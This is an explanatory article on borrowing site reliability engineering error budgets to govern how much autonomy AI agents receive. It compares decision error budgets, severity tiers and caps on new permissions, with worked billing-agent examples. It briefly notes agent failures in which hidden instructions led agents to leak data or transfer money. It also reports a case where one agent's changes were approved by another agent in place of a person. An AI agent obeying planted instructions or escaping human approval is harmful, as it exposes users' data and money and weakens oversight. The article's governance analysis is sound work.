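# Error budgets from site reliability engineering as a template for AI autonomy budgets

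## How an error budget works, and what an autonomy budget could mean

Google developed site reliability engineering (SRE) a little over two decades ago to keep large online services running. Its practitioners are software engineers who do work that other companies have usually left to a separate operations staff, and they automate as much of it as they can. One of their best-known tools is the error budget, a fixed amount of failure that a service is allowed in a given period. While some of the budget remains, developers can keep releasing new versions. When it runs out, releases stop until the service recovers.

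The idea has lately attracted people who run AI agents, which are systems that plan, call software tools and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. These people must repeatedly decide which actions an agent may take on its own, and some writers now propose governing those decisions with a budget. The phrase "autonomy budget" is in use but has no single agreed meaning. What it could sensibly mean depends on which parts of Google's mechanism one carries over.

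### Why Google does not aim for 100%

*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's first book on SRE, explains why the company does not aim for services that never fail. Reliability gets more expensive as it increases, and the next improvement may cost 100 times as much as the last. Part of that cost is redundant machinery, and the rest is the time of engineers who could have been building features that users would notice. Meanwhile the benefit shrinks, because a person whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% reliable one. Google has measured the ordinary error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. If a service fails less often than that, users cannot tell its failures from those of their own connection.

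The company's second argument, which matters more for what follows, is about change. According to Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of a later handbook, changes such as new features, security patches, new hardware and extra capacity are the number one source of outages. A team that held itself to 100% reliability could never update its service. It would also spend its days reacting to failures, since some are certain to happen.

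So somebody has to choose a lower target. In an interview with Murphy, *In Conversation*, Ben Treynor Sloss, the Google vice-president who led the SRE group, says that this is a product question, not a technical one. The right target is whatever will keep users happy, given what they pay and what else they could use. His one exception to the rule that 100% is the wrong target is a pacemaker, and that exception will matter when the service is an agent that can do serious harm. Google gives the example of a service with revenue of $1 million. Raising its target from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.09 percentage points of availability, worth $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. Not every service is tied so directly to revenue. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than it gave its business products, because YouTube was changing fast and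 rapid feature development mattered more.

Google treats the chosen target as a maximum as well as a minimum. A team that far exceeds it has passed up chances to add features, tidy its code or save money.

### From target to budget

The target, called the service level objective (SLO), is the share of good results that a service must reach over a stated period. Engineers measure performance against it by dividing the number of good events by the total number of events. A good event might be a web request that succeeds or a search that returns within a certain time.

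Google measures availability by the share of requests that succeed. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a daily target of 99.99% can fail up to 250 of them. Many companies count minutes of downtime instead, and a 99.99% target permits 52.56 minutes a year. That measure means little for Google because a service that runs in data centres around the world is nearly always up somewhere.

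The error budget is what the target leaves over:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × number of requests in the period

Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, describes a service that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks and has an SLO of 99.9%. Its error budget is the remaining 0.1%, so it may fail 1,000 requests in those four weeks. Google's other example covers a calendar quarter and has an SLO of 99.999%, which leaves an error budget of 0.001%. If a problem causes the service to fail 0.0002% of the quarter's expected queries, it uses 0.0002 ÷ 0.001, or 20%, of the budget.

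Engineers can compare very different kinds of failure by expressing each as a share of the error budget. In a hypothetical example from Google, a mobile game has an SLO of 97% and receives 3,663,253 requests in four weeks, which gives it a budget of 109,897 errors. A faulty release that the team takes four hours to reverse produces 14,066 errors, or 13% of the budget. A database server failure, followed by 20 hours of restoring from backups, produces about 72,000 errors, or 65%. But the server has failed once in five years, while two or three bad releases go out every year. On average the releases use about twice as much of the budget, so the team should fix its release process first.

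An error budget counts every failed request equally, even though some failures are worse than others. Google gives the example of an application for managing contacts. Profile pictures might occasionally fail to load, or the application might show a user's private contacts to someone else. Both failures could produce the same number of errors, but Google would take the whole service down to deal with the second. A team can reduce the problem by setting separate SLOs for different kinds of request or customer, such as 99.99% for paying customers and 99.9% for non-paying ones, but failures within each class still count equally.

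The window, the period over which the team counts failures, can follow the calendar or roll forward day by day. *Embracing Risk* describes quarterly budgets, which suit business planning. For general use, the later handbook recommends a rolling window of four weeks, because users do not forget an outage when a new month begins. A window of whole weeks also always contains the same number of weekends, so dips in weekend traffic do not distort comparisons. A quarterly budget resets in full on the first day of the new quarter, whereas under the rolling window a bad day counts until four weeks have passed.

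### The quarrel behind the budget

Error budgets came out of a conflict within Google as much as out of reliability theory. Managers judge product developers largely on speed, so developers want to release new code as soon as they can. Managers judge site reliability engineers on whether the service stays up, so these engineers have good reason to resist change. Developers also know how much testing went into a feature, while reliability engineers know how the live service is behaving. According to Google, the two groups therefore argue over how much to test, how often to release, and how long to try a new version on a small share of traffic before everyone gets it. Teams usually reached an informal compromise, but nobody could show that it was a good one and not just the result of one side negotiating better.

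The error budget puts a number where the haggling was. Google describes the procedure as a loop:

1. Product management sets the SLO for the quarter.
2. The monitoring system, which belongs to neither side of the argument, measures how the service actually performs.
3. The gap between the measured figure and the SLO is the unreliability that the service has left for the quarter.
4. While any of it is left, developers may push new releases. If failures use it up, releases halt for a time, and the company puts more work into testing and into making the system sturdier.

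Google mentions gentler versions of the last step, such as slowing releases as the budget runs low. It adds that the scheme relies on the SRE team having the authority to stop launches.

Treynor Sloss told Murphy that the great advantage of the loop is that reliability engineers no longer have to judge whether a particular launch is too risky, which they were poorly placed to do. Instead, they measure availability and enforce the budget. Because they cannot tell a well-tested release from a careless one, the only sure way to bring availability back up is to stop all releases except urgent fixes that improve it.

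He had not foreseen how developers would respond. Most Google services have many small development teams that share one error budget. A developer whose feature is due out next week does not want a colleague's half-tested feature to use up the budget today, so she asks their shared manager for more testing. Developers come to police one another, and they know far more about each other's work than the reliability engineers do. They also have a reason to release cautiously, by showing a feature to 1% of users first, since a fault then uses less of the budget. They have a reason to fix the service's background errors too, because a service that constantly fails at its permitted rate uses the whole budget and leaves none for releasing new features.

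Failures that aren't the team's fault, such as a network outage, also use up the budget. Google justifies this by saying that everyone shares responsibility for uptime.

The sources differ slightly on whether a team can change its SLO. Treynor Sloss insists that a development team that has missed its SLO cannot change its mind about what the SLO should have been. *Embracing Risk* says that a team having trouble launching features may choose to loosen its SLO to enlarge its budget. Both can hold if teams revise SLOs only at scheduled reviews and never during a halt, but a company that borrows the mechanism would have to write that rule down.

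### A written policy

An error budget policy sets out what happens when a budget runs low or runs out. Google wants product managers, developers and reliability engineers to agree to the policy in advance, and takes their failure to agree as a sign that the SLO is wrong. Thurgood's example policy covers an invented mobile game whose developers release new server code daily and new app versions weekly.

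If the service has met its SLO over the preceding four weeks, releases go ahead as usual. If it has exceeded its budget, the team begins a release freeze, halting all changes and releases except security fixes and fixes for P0 bugs until the service is back within its SLO. P0 is Google's label for the highest-priority bugs, for which everybody drops other work.

What the developers do during a freeze depends on its cause. They must work on reliability if their own bug or procedural mistake used up the budget, if an incident review shows a way to make the service less dependent on another system, or if errors that should have counted against the budget were miscategorized and left out. They may keep building features if a company-wide network problem caused the outage, or if another team's service caused it and that team has already frozen its own releases. They may also continue if the budget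 went to load tests, security testers' attacks, or miscategorized errors that affected no users.

These excuses apply to the team's working time, but Thurgood lists none for the freeze itself. On a literal reading, a team that is not to blame for an outage may keep writing features during the freeze but may not ship them.

The policy also requires a team to hold a postmortem, a written review of what went wrong, if a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget (more than 200 errors in the example of 1,000). The postmortem must produce at least one P0 task that addresses the root cause. If one type of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must put the problem on its plan for the next quarter as a P0. Disagreements about the calculation or about what the policy requires go to the chief technology officer, who decides.

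Thurgood presents the freeze as permission for a team to concentrate on reliability when the data show that reliability matters more than new features, and he writes that it is not intended as punishment. The design relies on a fact he also reports, that changes account for roughly 70% of Google's outages. Halting releases therefore removes much of the risk, and because developers want to release, it also gives them a reason to avoid a halt. For the template to work as well for AI agents, restricting their autonomy would need to have both effects.

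Writing for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Google staff credit SLOs and error budgets with much of the company's record, but say the growing complexity of its systems has since led them to adopt STAMP, a method of accident analysis from the engineer Nancy Leveson. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails and on ways to anticipate them. An error budget can register such an outage only after it has affected users.

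### What a grant of autonomy is

Applying this to AI agents requires an equivalent of the release, a discrete event that an operator can permit or hold back. The natural candidate is a grant of autonomy, a decision that lets an AI system take a class of action without prior human approval.

Granting an agent more autonomy is different from improving the agent. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) separates autonomy as a capability from autonomy as a right, which an agent has when somebody has given it authority to act. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds two scales on a similar distinction. One rates what an agent is technically able to do, and the other rates how much autonomy its operators allow it. The capability rating informs the allowed level but doesn't determine it. An operator can switch to a much stronger model without granting any more autonomy, or keep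 the same model and grant much more with one change to a permissions file.

Google's use of agents to run its services is a working example. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, sets out five autonomy levels, from L0 to L4, according to who performs each part of the response to an incident.

| Level | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Watches the service | Find the cause, choose a repair and make it |
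| L1, assisted | Watches the service and looks for the cause | Choose a repair and make it |
| L2, partial | Also makes the repair, once a person has agreed to it | Approve each repair |
| L3, high | Also approves its own repairs, within set bounds | Direct any response that takes many steps |
| L4, full | Runs the whole response, however many steps it takes | No fixed part in the response |

At L1, an agent may suggest the cause of a fault, and an engineer does the rest. At L2, the agent can make the repair itself, but only after a person has approved the plan. At L3, it detects, decides and acts alone within well-defined scenarios. At L4, it also handles unfamiliar incidents from start to finish and changes its approach if the first attempt fails. By the definition above, the moves up to L1 and L2 grant nothing, since a human still approves every action. The move from L2 to L3 is a grant,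 and the move to L4 is a wider one.

Google considers the step from L2 to L3 critical and demands more rigour there than at lower levels. Agents start at L2. They advance only for specific, bounded scenarios, after a sustained and statistically significant record of success on past incidents for which human experts have verified the right answer.

Permission attaches to scenarios, so one agent can operate at two levels at once. Google sends its AI Operator agent first to many production alerts. The agent works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept its proposal, and at L3 for minor incidents, which it resolves on its own. Counting grants therefore means counting pairs of an agent and a class of action, rather than agents alone.

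Grants can also shrink. If an agent asks to act alone at L3 and the control software finds the risk too high at that moment, the software lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. In a severe outage, engineers can revoke L3 permissions across the whole fleet with what Papapanagiotou and colleagues call a red button.

Error budgets already play a small part in this arrangement. Before an agent acts, the system assesses the action's risk, taking into account the remaining error budget, active incidents, other deployments under way and the time of day. Here the budget only informs a judgement about a single action. Using a budget to govern the agent's standing permissions would go much further.

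### Two meanings of "autonomy budget"

People have applied the word "budget" to agents in several ways, some of which have little to do with SRE. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, imagines a control system that grants coding agents autonomy within limits on cost, reliability and human reviewers' attention, and lists the "Autonomy Budget" among constructs not yet validated. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it would be to undo. The agent keeps a running total and must get new human authorisation when it reaches a limit set by the commander. This limits irreversible actions within a mission, but not how many new permissions the agent's operators may grant. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a third-party body issue a certificate fixing the highest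 level of autonomy at which a given agent may operate in a given environment. Unlike a budget, the certificate covers no set period and has no allowance that the agent can use up.

Two other proposals borrow more directly from SRE, but they borrow different parts. Google's budget limits bad outcomes by controlling launches, but it sets no fixed limit on launches. Treynor Sloss tells a team that is meeting its SLO to launch whatever it wants.

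A decision error budget keeps that structure. It counts an agent's bad decisions in place of a service's failed requests, and it makes autonomy the lever. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, a scheme for governing agents inside companies, write it as

B = (1 − SLO) × N

where N is the number of decisions that the agents make. Actions that the agent hallucinated, breaches of its permitted scope or of company policy, and cost overruns all use up B, alongside ordinary failures. If the agents make 20,000 decisions in four weeks and the company sets an SLO of 99.5%, they may get 100 wrong. The level of autonomy is then a function of the budget remaining, and the function never falls as the remainder grows. Operators widen the agents' scope while plenty is left, move back towards human review as it drains, and stop all expansion when it is gone. Telukunta and colleagues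 believe that nobody had stated this mechanism before. They have not tested it either: their three empirical studies concern incident records, the tools on the market and the maturity of companies' deployments.

A grant cap directly limits how much autonomy a company grants. For example, a company might decide to move no more than five classes of action from L2 to L3 in any quarter. A sixth would have to wait, however good the agents' record. The equivalent for releases would be a rule that a team may ship only so many versions a quarter even if the service never fails, and Google's practice includes no such rule.

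The two limits can lead to opposite decisions about the same agents. If a fleet goes a whole quarter with almost no counted errors, its decision error budget is nearly untouched. Under that budget alone, operators may extend autonomy as fast as they like, but under the cap they must stop at five grants. If a fleet makes so many errors that the budget runs out, the budget stops expansion, but a company that relies on the cap alone can still make five grants. A company could adopt both limits, in which case each new grant would need room under the cap and some budget left.

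They also require different things of the people who run them. A decision error budget works only if somebody can recognise bad decisions before the window closes. A grant cap needs no record of errors, but somebody must decide how large each grant is. Otherwise, permission to restart a stalled job would count the same as permission to redirect a region's traffic. Anyone who wants the cap to apply even when the error record is clean must believe that a clean record can leave out something important.

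## The case for letting measured errors set an agent's autonomy

Without a budget, a company that wants to let an agent act alone has to rely on somebody's judgement. A manager approves the agent after seeing a demonstration or a test score, and the permission lasts until somebody remembers to withdraw it. Telukunta and colleagues want to replace this approval with a record of measured errors. Under their CASE framework, an agent earns autonomy by staying within its error budget and loses it by exceeding that budget.

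The argument starts from the same kind of conflict that led Google to use error budgets. The people who built an agent want it to do more, and the people who answer for its mistakes want it to do less. According to an unsigned practitioner's blog, iamstackwell-com.pages.dev, decisions about autonomy become emotional without a budget, with one person saying the agent is doing fine and another disagreeing. If both sides agree beforehand how many errors they will accept, they only have to compare the measured errors with that limit. They still have to argue about the limit, but only once, before either side knows which of them it will favour.

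An agreed target also limits how far cautious people can restrict an agent. A company that sets a target of 99.5% has accepted that one decision in 200 will be bad. Its risk officer then cannot justify restricting an agent that gets one in 500 wrong just because she remembers the last mistake. GenBrain AI, which runs six agents in production roles and sells a platform for doing the same, goes further and treats an agent that consistently uses less than 20% of its budget as underused, giving it wider tasks or new tools, according to agent.ceo's *Agent Error Budgets* (2026).

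Scale gives another reason. Telukunta and colleagues borrow a principle from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who held that a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if it has as many responses as the system has ways of going wrong. They write it for human oversight of agents as

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

V_agents is the variety of behaviour agents can produce, V_human is the variety their supervisors can handle unaided, and G is the gain from tools that sort and summarise cases for those supervisors. V_human is fixed, while V_agents grows steeply with the number of agents, their tools and their freedom. Unless a company that automates the deployment of agents raises G at the same pace, the agents will produce more variety than its supervisors can handle, and individual approvals will become a formality. The paper acknowledges that nobody can measure these quantities exactly. But the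 direction of the argument is plausible, and it favours a control that uses one measurement for a whole fleet over one that needs a meeting for each permission.

Companies may also welcome a running count of errors, which would give them evidence for validating AI agents. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals by Bob Laliberte, an analyst at TheCube Research. About 28.5% were using AI for autonomous actions in networking, and 59.7% named trust, or the time needed to validate the technology, as the biggest barrier to doing so.

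### What the CASE equations require

CASE ties the decision error budget, B = (1 − SLO) × N, to autonomy with a second equation:

a(t) = g(B_remaining(t)), where g is monotone non-decreasing

Here a(t) is the agent's autonomy at time t, and the only condition on g is that autonomy never rises as the budget falls. A function that gave the same autonomy at every level of the budget would satisfy this condition, so how autonomy responds to the budget depends mostly on the instructions to widen, narrow or halt, which Telukunta and colleagues add in words. They leave the company to choose the thresholds, the length of the window and the steps on the scale.

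For an agent that sorts service requests, they list five signals a company could collect at each decision: the verdict of an automatic guardrail, a grade from a model acting as judge, the distance between the agent's current plan and its instructions, the number of forbidden actions it attempted, and how fast it is using up its budget. Since each signal is noisy, they combine all five into one estimate and call for more human review when that estimate is uncertain.

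Taken literally, the second equation gives a brand-new agent the most freedom, because it has not yet made any mistakes. The paper describes autonomy as earned, so this is presumably unintended, but the equation has no term for the length of the agent's record. The practitioner at iamstackwell-com.pages.dev proposes rules that take it into account. An agent that stays within budget for 30 days might handle more volume, and after 60 days it might skip one manual review step in low-risk cases. If it uses up its budget twice in a quarter, it loses permissions until the controls improve.

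B also grows with N. If an agent takes on enough extra work to make 40,000 decisions in a period instead of 20,000, a 99.5% target allows it 200 bad decisions instead of 100. The company has accepted twice as many mistakes without changing its target. That is normal for a web service, where twice the traffic brings twice the benefit, but whether it is acceptable for an agent depends on how much harm the mistakes do.

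### A bad week

Suppose a software company has a billing agent that answers customers' questions, changes subscriptions and issues refunds. It makes 1,000 decisions on each working day, or 20,000 in a rolling four-week window, so a 99.5% target again allows 100 bad ones. The company picks these thresholds:

- With more than 50 bad decisions left, the agent acts alone and the company may give it new kinds of action.
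- With 25 to 50 left, the agent keeps its permissions but gets no new ones.
- With 1 to 24 left, an employee approves every refund and subscription change, while the agent still answers questions alone.
- With none left, an employee approves everything.

In an ordinary week the agent makes two bad decisions a day, so the window contains 40 and 60 remain in the budget. Then, on a Monday, the company changes its refund rules and nobody updates the agent's instructions.

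| Day | Bad decisions | Budget left that evening | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 14 | 48 | No new permissions |
| Tuesday | 20 | 30 | No further change |
| Wednesday | 20 | 12 | Employees approve refunds and subscription changes from Thursday |
| Thursday | 6 | 8 | Approval continues; engineers find the old instructions |
| Friday | 2 | 8 | Approval continues |

Each evening's figure also gains two, because the oldest day drops out of the window and takes its two errors with it.

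Nobody had to call a meeting or establish whether the agent was to blame before limiting it. The week's errors also used more than 20% of the budget, the level at which Thurgood's policy for Google would require a written review. But the rule was slow, and the agent had already made 54 bad decisions by the time employees took over the approvals.

An alert on the burn rate would have given an earlier warning. The burn rate is the speed at which a service is using its budget, divided by the speed that would use it up exactly at the end of the window. Here that second speed is five bad decisions a day, so Monday's 14 were a burn rate of 2.8, and an alert set at 2 would have gone off that evening.

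Permissions also return slowly under this rule. Engineers fixed the fault on Thursday, but the bad days stay in the window for four weeks. If the agent returns to two errors a day, it will act alone again only after 19 working days of supervision. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 daily decisions are refunds or subscription changes, and an employee needs three minutes to check each. The checks would take 15 hours a day, which is full-time work for two people for nearly four weeks, starting at a day's notice. A company that lacks those two people will either stop issuing refunds or approve them without looking. Returning decisions to human review requires spare reviewers, and the CASE argument about scale implies that a company with many agents will not have them.

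### Budgets for money, risk and attention

Bhati's proposed "Agentic Autonomy Budget" for coding agents gives reviewers' time its own budget, alongside money and risk. The money budget covers computing, tools and repeated attempts. The risk budget covers the expected damage from a failure, how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. The attention budget covers the time people spend clarifying, reviewing, approving and cleaning up. A task is suitable for an agent only if it fits within all three.

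Within those limits, Bhati would have a control system choose the plan p that maximises

E(V_prod(p)) − λC(p) − μE(L_failure(p)) − νH(p)

V_prod is the value of the work that reaches production, C its cost, L_failure the loss if it fails, and H the human attention it needs. E marks an expected value, and the weights λ, μ and ν express how much the organisation cares about each kind of cost. Security rules and SLOs apply regardless of the score. Bhati wants the formula to stop organisations from giving an engineer repetitive work that an agent could do safely, and from letting an agent spend millions of tokens on work that people can hardly check.

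His evidence that attention is scarce comes from software teams. At Google, the author of an average code change spends about 60 minutes getting it through review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that autonomous coding agents had raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180% but releases by only 30%. Bhati concludes that checking code, rather than writing it, now limits what teams can ship.

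Bhati's formula forecasts the loss from a task before the agent starts, whereas the CASE budget counts what went wrong afterwards. Bhati's approach can therefore keep an agent away from a dangerous task that it has never attempted, which no record of errors could do. But somebody has to choose μ, the weight on expected failures, and that choice brings back much of the disagreement that an agreed error count was supposed to settle. The schemes could work together, because Bhati includes the use of an error budget in his risk budget and wants the control system to revise its policies in response to rollbacks, escaped defects and reviewers' corrections.

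### Software that already has error budgets for agents

Companies can set up error budgets for agents today. Microsoft (2026) released an open-source toolkit for governing agents in April and listed borrowing SRE practices among the lessons from building it. One component, *Agent SRE*, is available as a public preview. Its sample configuration for a customer-support agent sets a target of 99.5% successful tasks over 30 days and an average cost of $0.50 per task. It warns operators when the agent uses up its error budget at twice the sustainable rate and pages an engineer at ten times the sustainable rate.

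The package also uses the budget to control the release of new versions of an agent. In the sample, a new version first runs in a preview on all traffic, then handles 5% of real requests, then 25%, then all of them. The software restores the old version if the burn rate exceeds five or if the new version breaks a policy even once.

All this is close to Google's original practice, but it falls short of the CASE rule in one respect. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* specification lists four possible responses when an agent has used its whole budget: send an alert, halt new deployments, trip a circuit breaker that cuts the agent off, or slow down the requests it receives. None of these leaves the agent running while a person approves its actions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes a separate component that scores trust in agents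 from 0 to 1000 across five tiers. According to Microsoft's documentation, that score feeds into the reliability targets, but CASE needs the reverse. A company that wanted the budget to set permissions would have to build that connection itself.

An agent's target could be based on the failure rate of human work. A personal blog, clouatre-ca.pages.dev, gives AI-written deployments a separate budget with a target success rate of 99.5%, against 99.0% for deployments written by people, so the AI is allowed half the failure rate. An alert goes off at a burn rate of 14.4, meaning that more than 7.2% of AI deployments failed in the past hour. At that rate, a monthly budget would last about two days. Starting from the human record makes the target easier to defend, since few people can object to holding an agent to a stricter standard than the staff it assists. This works only if the company has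 been counting its employees' failures in the same way.

### One payment, one clumsy reply

In the billing example, suppose the agent has a quiet month and then pays $40,000 to a fraudster without authorisation. The payment uses one unit of the budget, the same as a clumsy reply. The budget still allows 59 more bad decisions, so the company may give the agent new permissions the next morning.

Google's budgets have the same defect, but a web service mostly fails by not answering, which limits the damage, while an agent fails by taking a wrong action. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a paper on customer service, points out that once an AI system can change records, its error may be a wrong refund, a wrong cancellation or a commitment to a customer, not just a wrong answer. *Separating Capability from Permission* distinguishes actions by whether they can be reversed. A company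 can undo an agent's change to a code repository, but not the commands an agent sends to a chemical plant.

Defenders of error budgets reply that a company should keep several. *Agent Evals Need Incident Budgets, Not Just Accuracy*, a practitioner's blog post, sorts failures into four severity tiers and gives each its own allowance over a rolling window. The post sets the top allowance at "effectively zero" and leaves the other figures open. For the billing agent, a company might fill it in like this:

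| Tier | Failure | Example | Allowance in 20,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | Irreversible or external act without authorisation | Payment to a stranger's account | 0 |
| SEV-2 | Wrong act that the company can reverse | Refund of the wrong amount | 10 |
| SEV-3 | Task abandoned safely, with notice to the user | Request the agent could not complete | 90 |
| SEV-4 | Small inefficiency | Repeated look-up of the same invoice | 400 |

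The CASE rule works better with several budgets, as long as the agent's autonomy is the lowest level that any of them allows. Twelve of the 14 errors on that bad Monday were wrong refunds, more than the whole SEV-2 allowance. With separate budgets, the company would have taken over refunds on Monday evening instead of after Wednesday, and it could have left the agent's other permissions alone.

Other writers divide the budget differently. Grafana Labs' *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?* sets a separate budget for each behaviour, such as staying faithful to the source material, doing what the user asked and avoiding toxic language, because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. A second language model scores the conversations, and four or above on a scale of one to five, for example, might count as a pass. agent.ceo sets budgets by the damage each agent could do,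 from 1% for the agent that makes strategic decisions to 5% for the one that writes marketing posts. Telukunta and colleagues mention a dashboard that shows the budget by class of violation, though their equation adds all the classes together.

A company can normally watch an error budget shrink and act before it runs out, but the budget of zero for SEV-1 failures gives no warning. The company either never lets the agent act alone where such a failure is possible, or lets it do so until the first one and then stops it. Microsoft's sample rollback after a single policy violation is an example of the second approach. Even after 20,000 decisions without a SEV-1 failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 6,700, and at that rate it should expect three in the next 20,000.

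The CASE framework therefore also uses approval gates for the worst cases, requiring a person to approve high-consequence actions in advance. These gates depend on the kind of action, regardless of the agent's record. The severity reply works for frequent mistakes that a company can repair, which probably make up most of a billing or support agent's errors, but it doesn't cover losses that nobody could accept even once.

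### What anyone has tested

Telukunta and colleagues support CASE with three studies. The framework has four layers, covering single agents, groups of interacting agents, teams of people and agents, and the operation of a whole fleet. The budget rule is part of the fleet layer.

The first study collected 62 documented failures of AI agents, most of them from the AI Incident Database and from accounts by companies and security researchers. A language model extracted the features of each case, and fixed rules then assigned it to the earliest layer that could have stopped it. When a model from another company repeated the work, the two agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The single-agent layer was the earliest in 52 cases. But most failures involved several layers, and weaknesses in fleet operation played some part in 79% of them.

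This suggests that companies need better operational controls, but not that an error budget would have prevented any of the failures. The most common kinds of failure in the single-agent layer included hidden instructions that made an agent leak data and ones that made it transfer money. Each failure would have used one unit of a budget that counts every decision equally. According to the paper, public records over-represent spectacular failures, so ordinary errors may be more common than the collection implies.

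The second study examined the documentation of 22 tools for running agents. None had full support for monitoring how agents affect one another, while 41% had full support for fleet operation. A tool could earn the full rating for fleet operation by documenting any one of ten mechanisms, only one of which is budget-controlled autonomy, so the 41% figure does not measure how many tools offer it. Microsoft's Agent SRE was not in the sample.

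The third study scored 35 publicly described company deployments from 0 to 1 on each layer and combined the scores as

0.6 × the lowest layer score + 0.4 × the average

All 35 deployments fell into the bottom of five maturity bands. The top band requires that an error budget control autonomy, but a low score doesn't rule out that practice. Every deployment scored zero on monitoring interactions between agents, which kept its total down however well it ran its fleet. The study also counted a practice as absent if the company had not described it in public.

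None of the three studies tests the budget rule. The authors say they have run a mechanism for each of their principles at very large companies, but the lessons they report are about gaps in monitoring, the limits of human oversight and the need to practise emergency procedures. They give no figures for an agent whose autonomy rose or fell with its budget.

agent.ceo does publish figures, from the company's own six agents over three months. Software checks each task, and a failure on the first attempt counts against that agent's monthly budget. The agent gets a warning at 80% of the budget. At 100% it enters "conservative mode", in which it uses only prompts with a documented success rate of at least 95%, may not try new tools, needs a manager's approval for anything out of the ordinary and gets one retry before it must escalate.

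In the third month, the strategy agent failed on 0.7% of its tasks against a budget of 1.0%, and the marketing agent on 3.2% against 5.0%. The infrastructure agent exceeded its 3.0% budget, reaching 4.8%, after an experiment with a new deployment method caused two failed deployments and a rollback. It spent the remaining three weeks in conservative mode, limited to proven scripts. When its budget reset, it tried the method again with a different configuration and succeeded. This is the closest thing to the CASE rule in operation, though perhaps without the human review, because the agent needed the CTO's approval to change the deployment process, and CTO is the title of another of the six agents.

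The counts may also be too small to support the decision. The company's own example is an agent with 300 tasks a month and a 3% budget, which allows nine failures. If that agent's true failure rate is only four-fifths of the permitted rate, and its failures are independent, it will still exceed its budget by chance in about one month in five. The billing agent, with 20,000 decisions, would do so about one time in a hundred if it also failed at four-fifths of its permitted rate.

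GenBrain AI reports that by the third month its agents completed 12% more tasks, passed 9% more on the first attempt and cost 15% less per task, and it attributes each gain to an experiment that the error budget permitted. The company sells the platform and ran no comparison group of agents without budgets. Agents whose operators were still improving their prompts and tools might have made the same gains under any rule.

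## The case for capping new autonomy in each period

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a pure grant cap, which would limit new permissions regardless of how well the agents had performed. The case for one relies on analogies with aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors, where governments have directly limited the number of new ones or their combined risk, and on what researchers have written about supervising agents.

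The case for a cap starts from a weakness of error budgets. A shrinking budget is a warning of frequent small mistakes, but the first sign of a rare, severe incident in the record is the incident itself.

A period without incidents makes this worse, because the CASE rule treats an unspent budget as a reason to widen the agents' permissions. Suppose a company lets its agents take five new classes of action alone, and each carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious incident per quarter. The company has a 99.5% chance of getting through the first quarter without a serious incident. If each permission were ten times as dangerous, the chance would still be 95.1%. A clean quarter is therefore almost no evidence that the permissions are safe, yet under the error budget it allows the company to grant more.

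Approvals also tend to come one at a time, often from different managers. The head of support approves refunds and the head of infrastructure approves restarts. Each considers a single small risk, and nobody is responsible for adding the risks together.

### Forty small approvals

Suppose the company has a cap of five grants a quarter and uses it fully, and that every grant takes effect at the start of its quarter. If each grant in force adds a chance r of a serious incident per quarter, and N grants are in force, then

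chance of at least one serious incident in the quarter = 1 − (1 − r)^N

With r at 1 in 1,000, the risk grows like this:

| Quarter | Grants in force | Chance of an incident in that quarter | Chance of at least one incident so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 20 | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 6 | 30 | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 40 | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| 16 | 80 | 7.7% | 49.4% |

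The last column adds up the quarters each grant has been in force. Over eight quarters, the total is 5 + 10 + 15 and so on up to 40, or 180, and 1 − 0.999^180 is about 16.5%.

The company never exceeded its cap. Each manager accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000, which may have been reasonable, but together those risks added up to about 1 in 25 every quarter. The board might well have refused if someone had asked it to approve that total at the outset.

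An error budget probably would not have blocked the grants either. The company has a five-in-six chance of reaching the end of the second year without a serious incident. If the grants were ten times as dangerous, that chance would be only 16%, so a clean record by then is real evidence that they are not. But the company will have made 40 grants before it has that evidence.

The sum assumes that the risks are independent, equal and constant, and real grants will depart from all three assumptions.

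If 40 grants all rely on the same model, their failures may happen together. If each grant's own risk is unchanged, an incident in any given quarter is then less likely. In the extreme case, the chance of an incident in a quarter stays at 1 in 1,000, the same as for a single grant, but any incident makes all 40 grants fail at once.

Counting grants is misleading when their risks differ. One grant with a risk of 1 in 100 adds about as much risk as ten of the grants in the table.

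The assumption of constant risk matters most, because capping the rate of new grants can limit total risk only if each grant becomes less risky with age.

### Limiting the rate or limiting the total

A rate cap limits how fast the number of grants in force rises, but it doesn't limit the total. A company that makes 20 grants a quarter has 40 in force after two quarters, while a company that makes five a quarter takes eight quarters to reach 40. The slower company benefits from six more quarters in which to find problems. If it finds none and withdraws no grants, it ends up with the same risk as the faster company.

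A ceiling on grants in force deals with this directly. If the company stops at 20, which it reaches in the fourth quarter, the quarterly chance stays at 2.0%, and the chance of at least one incident over the eight quarters falls from 16.5% to 12.2%. The company can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. If p is the highest quarterly chance of an incident that it will tolerate, then

largest number of grants in force = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − r)

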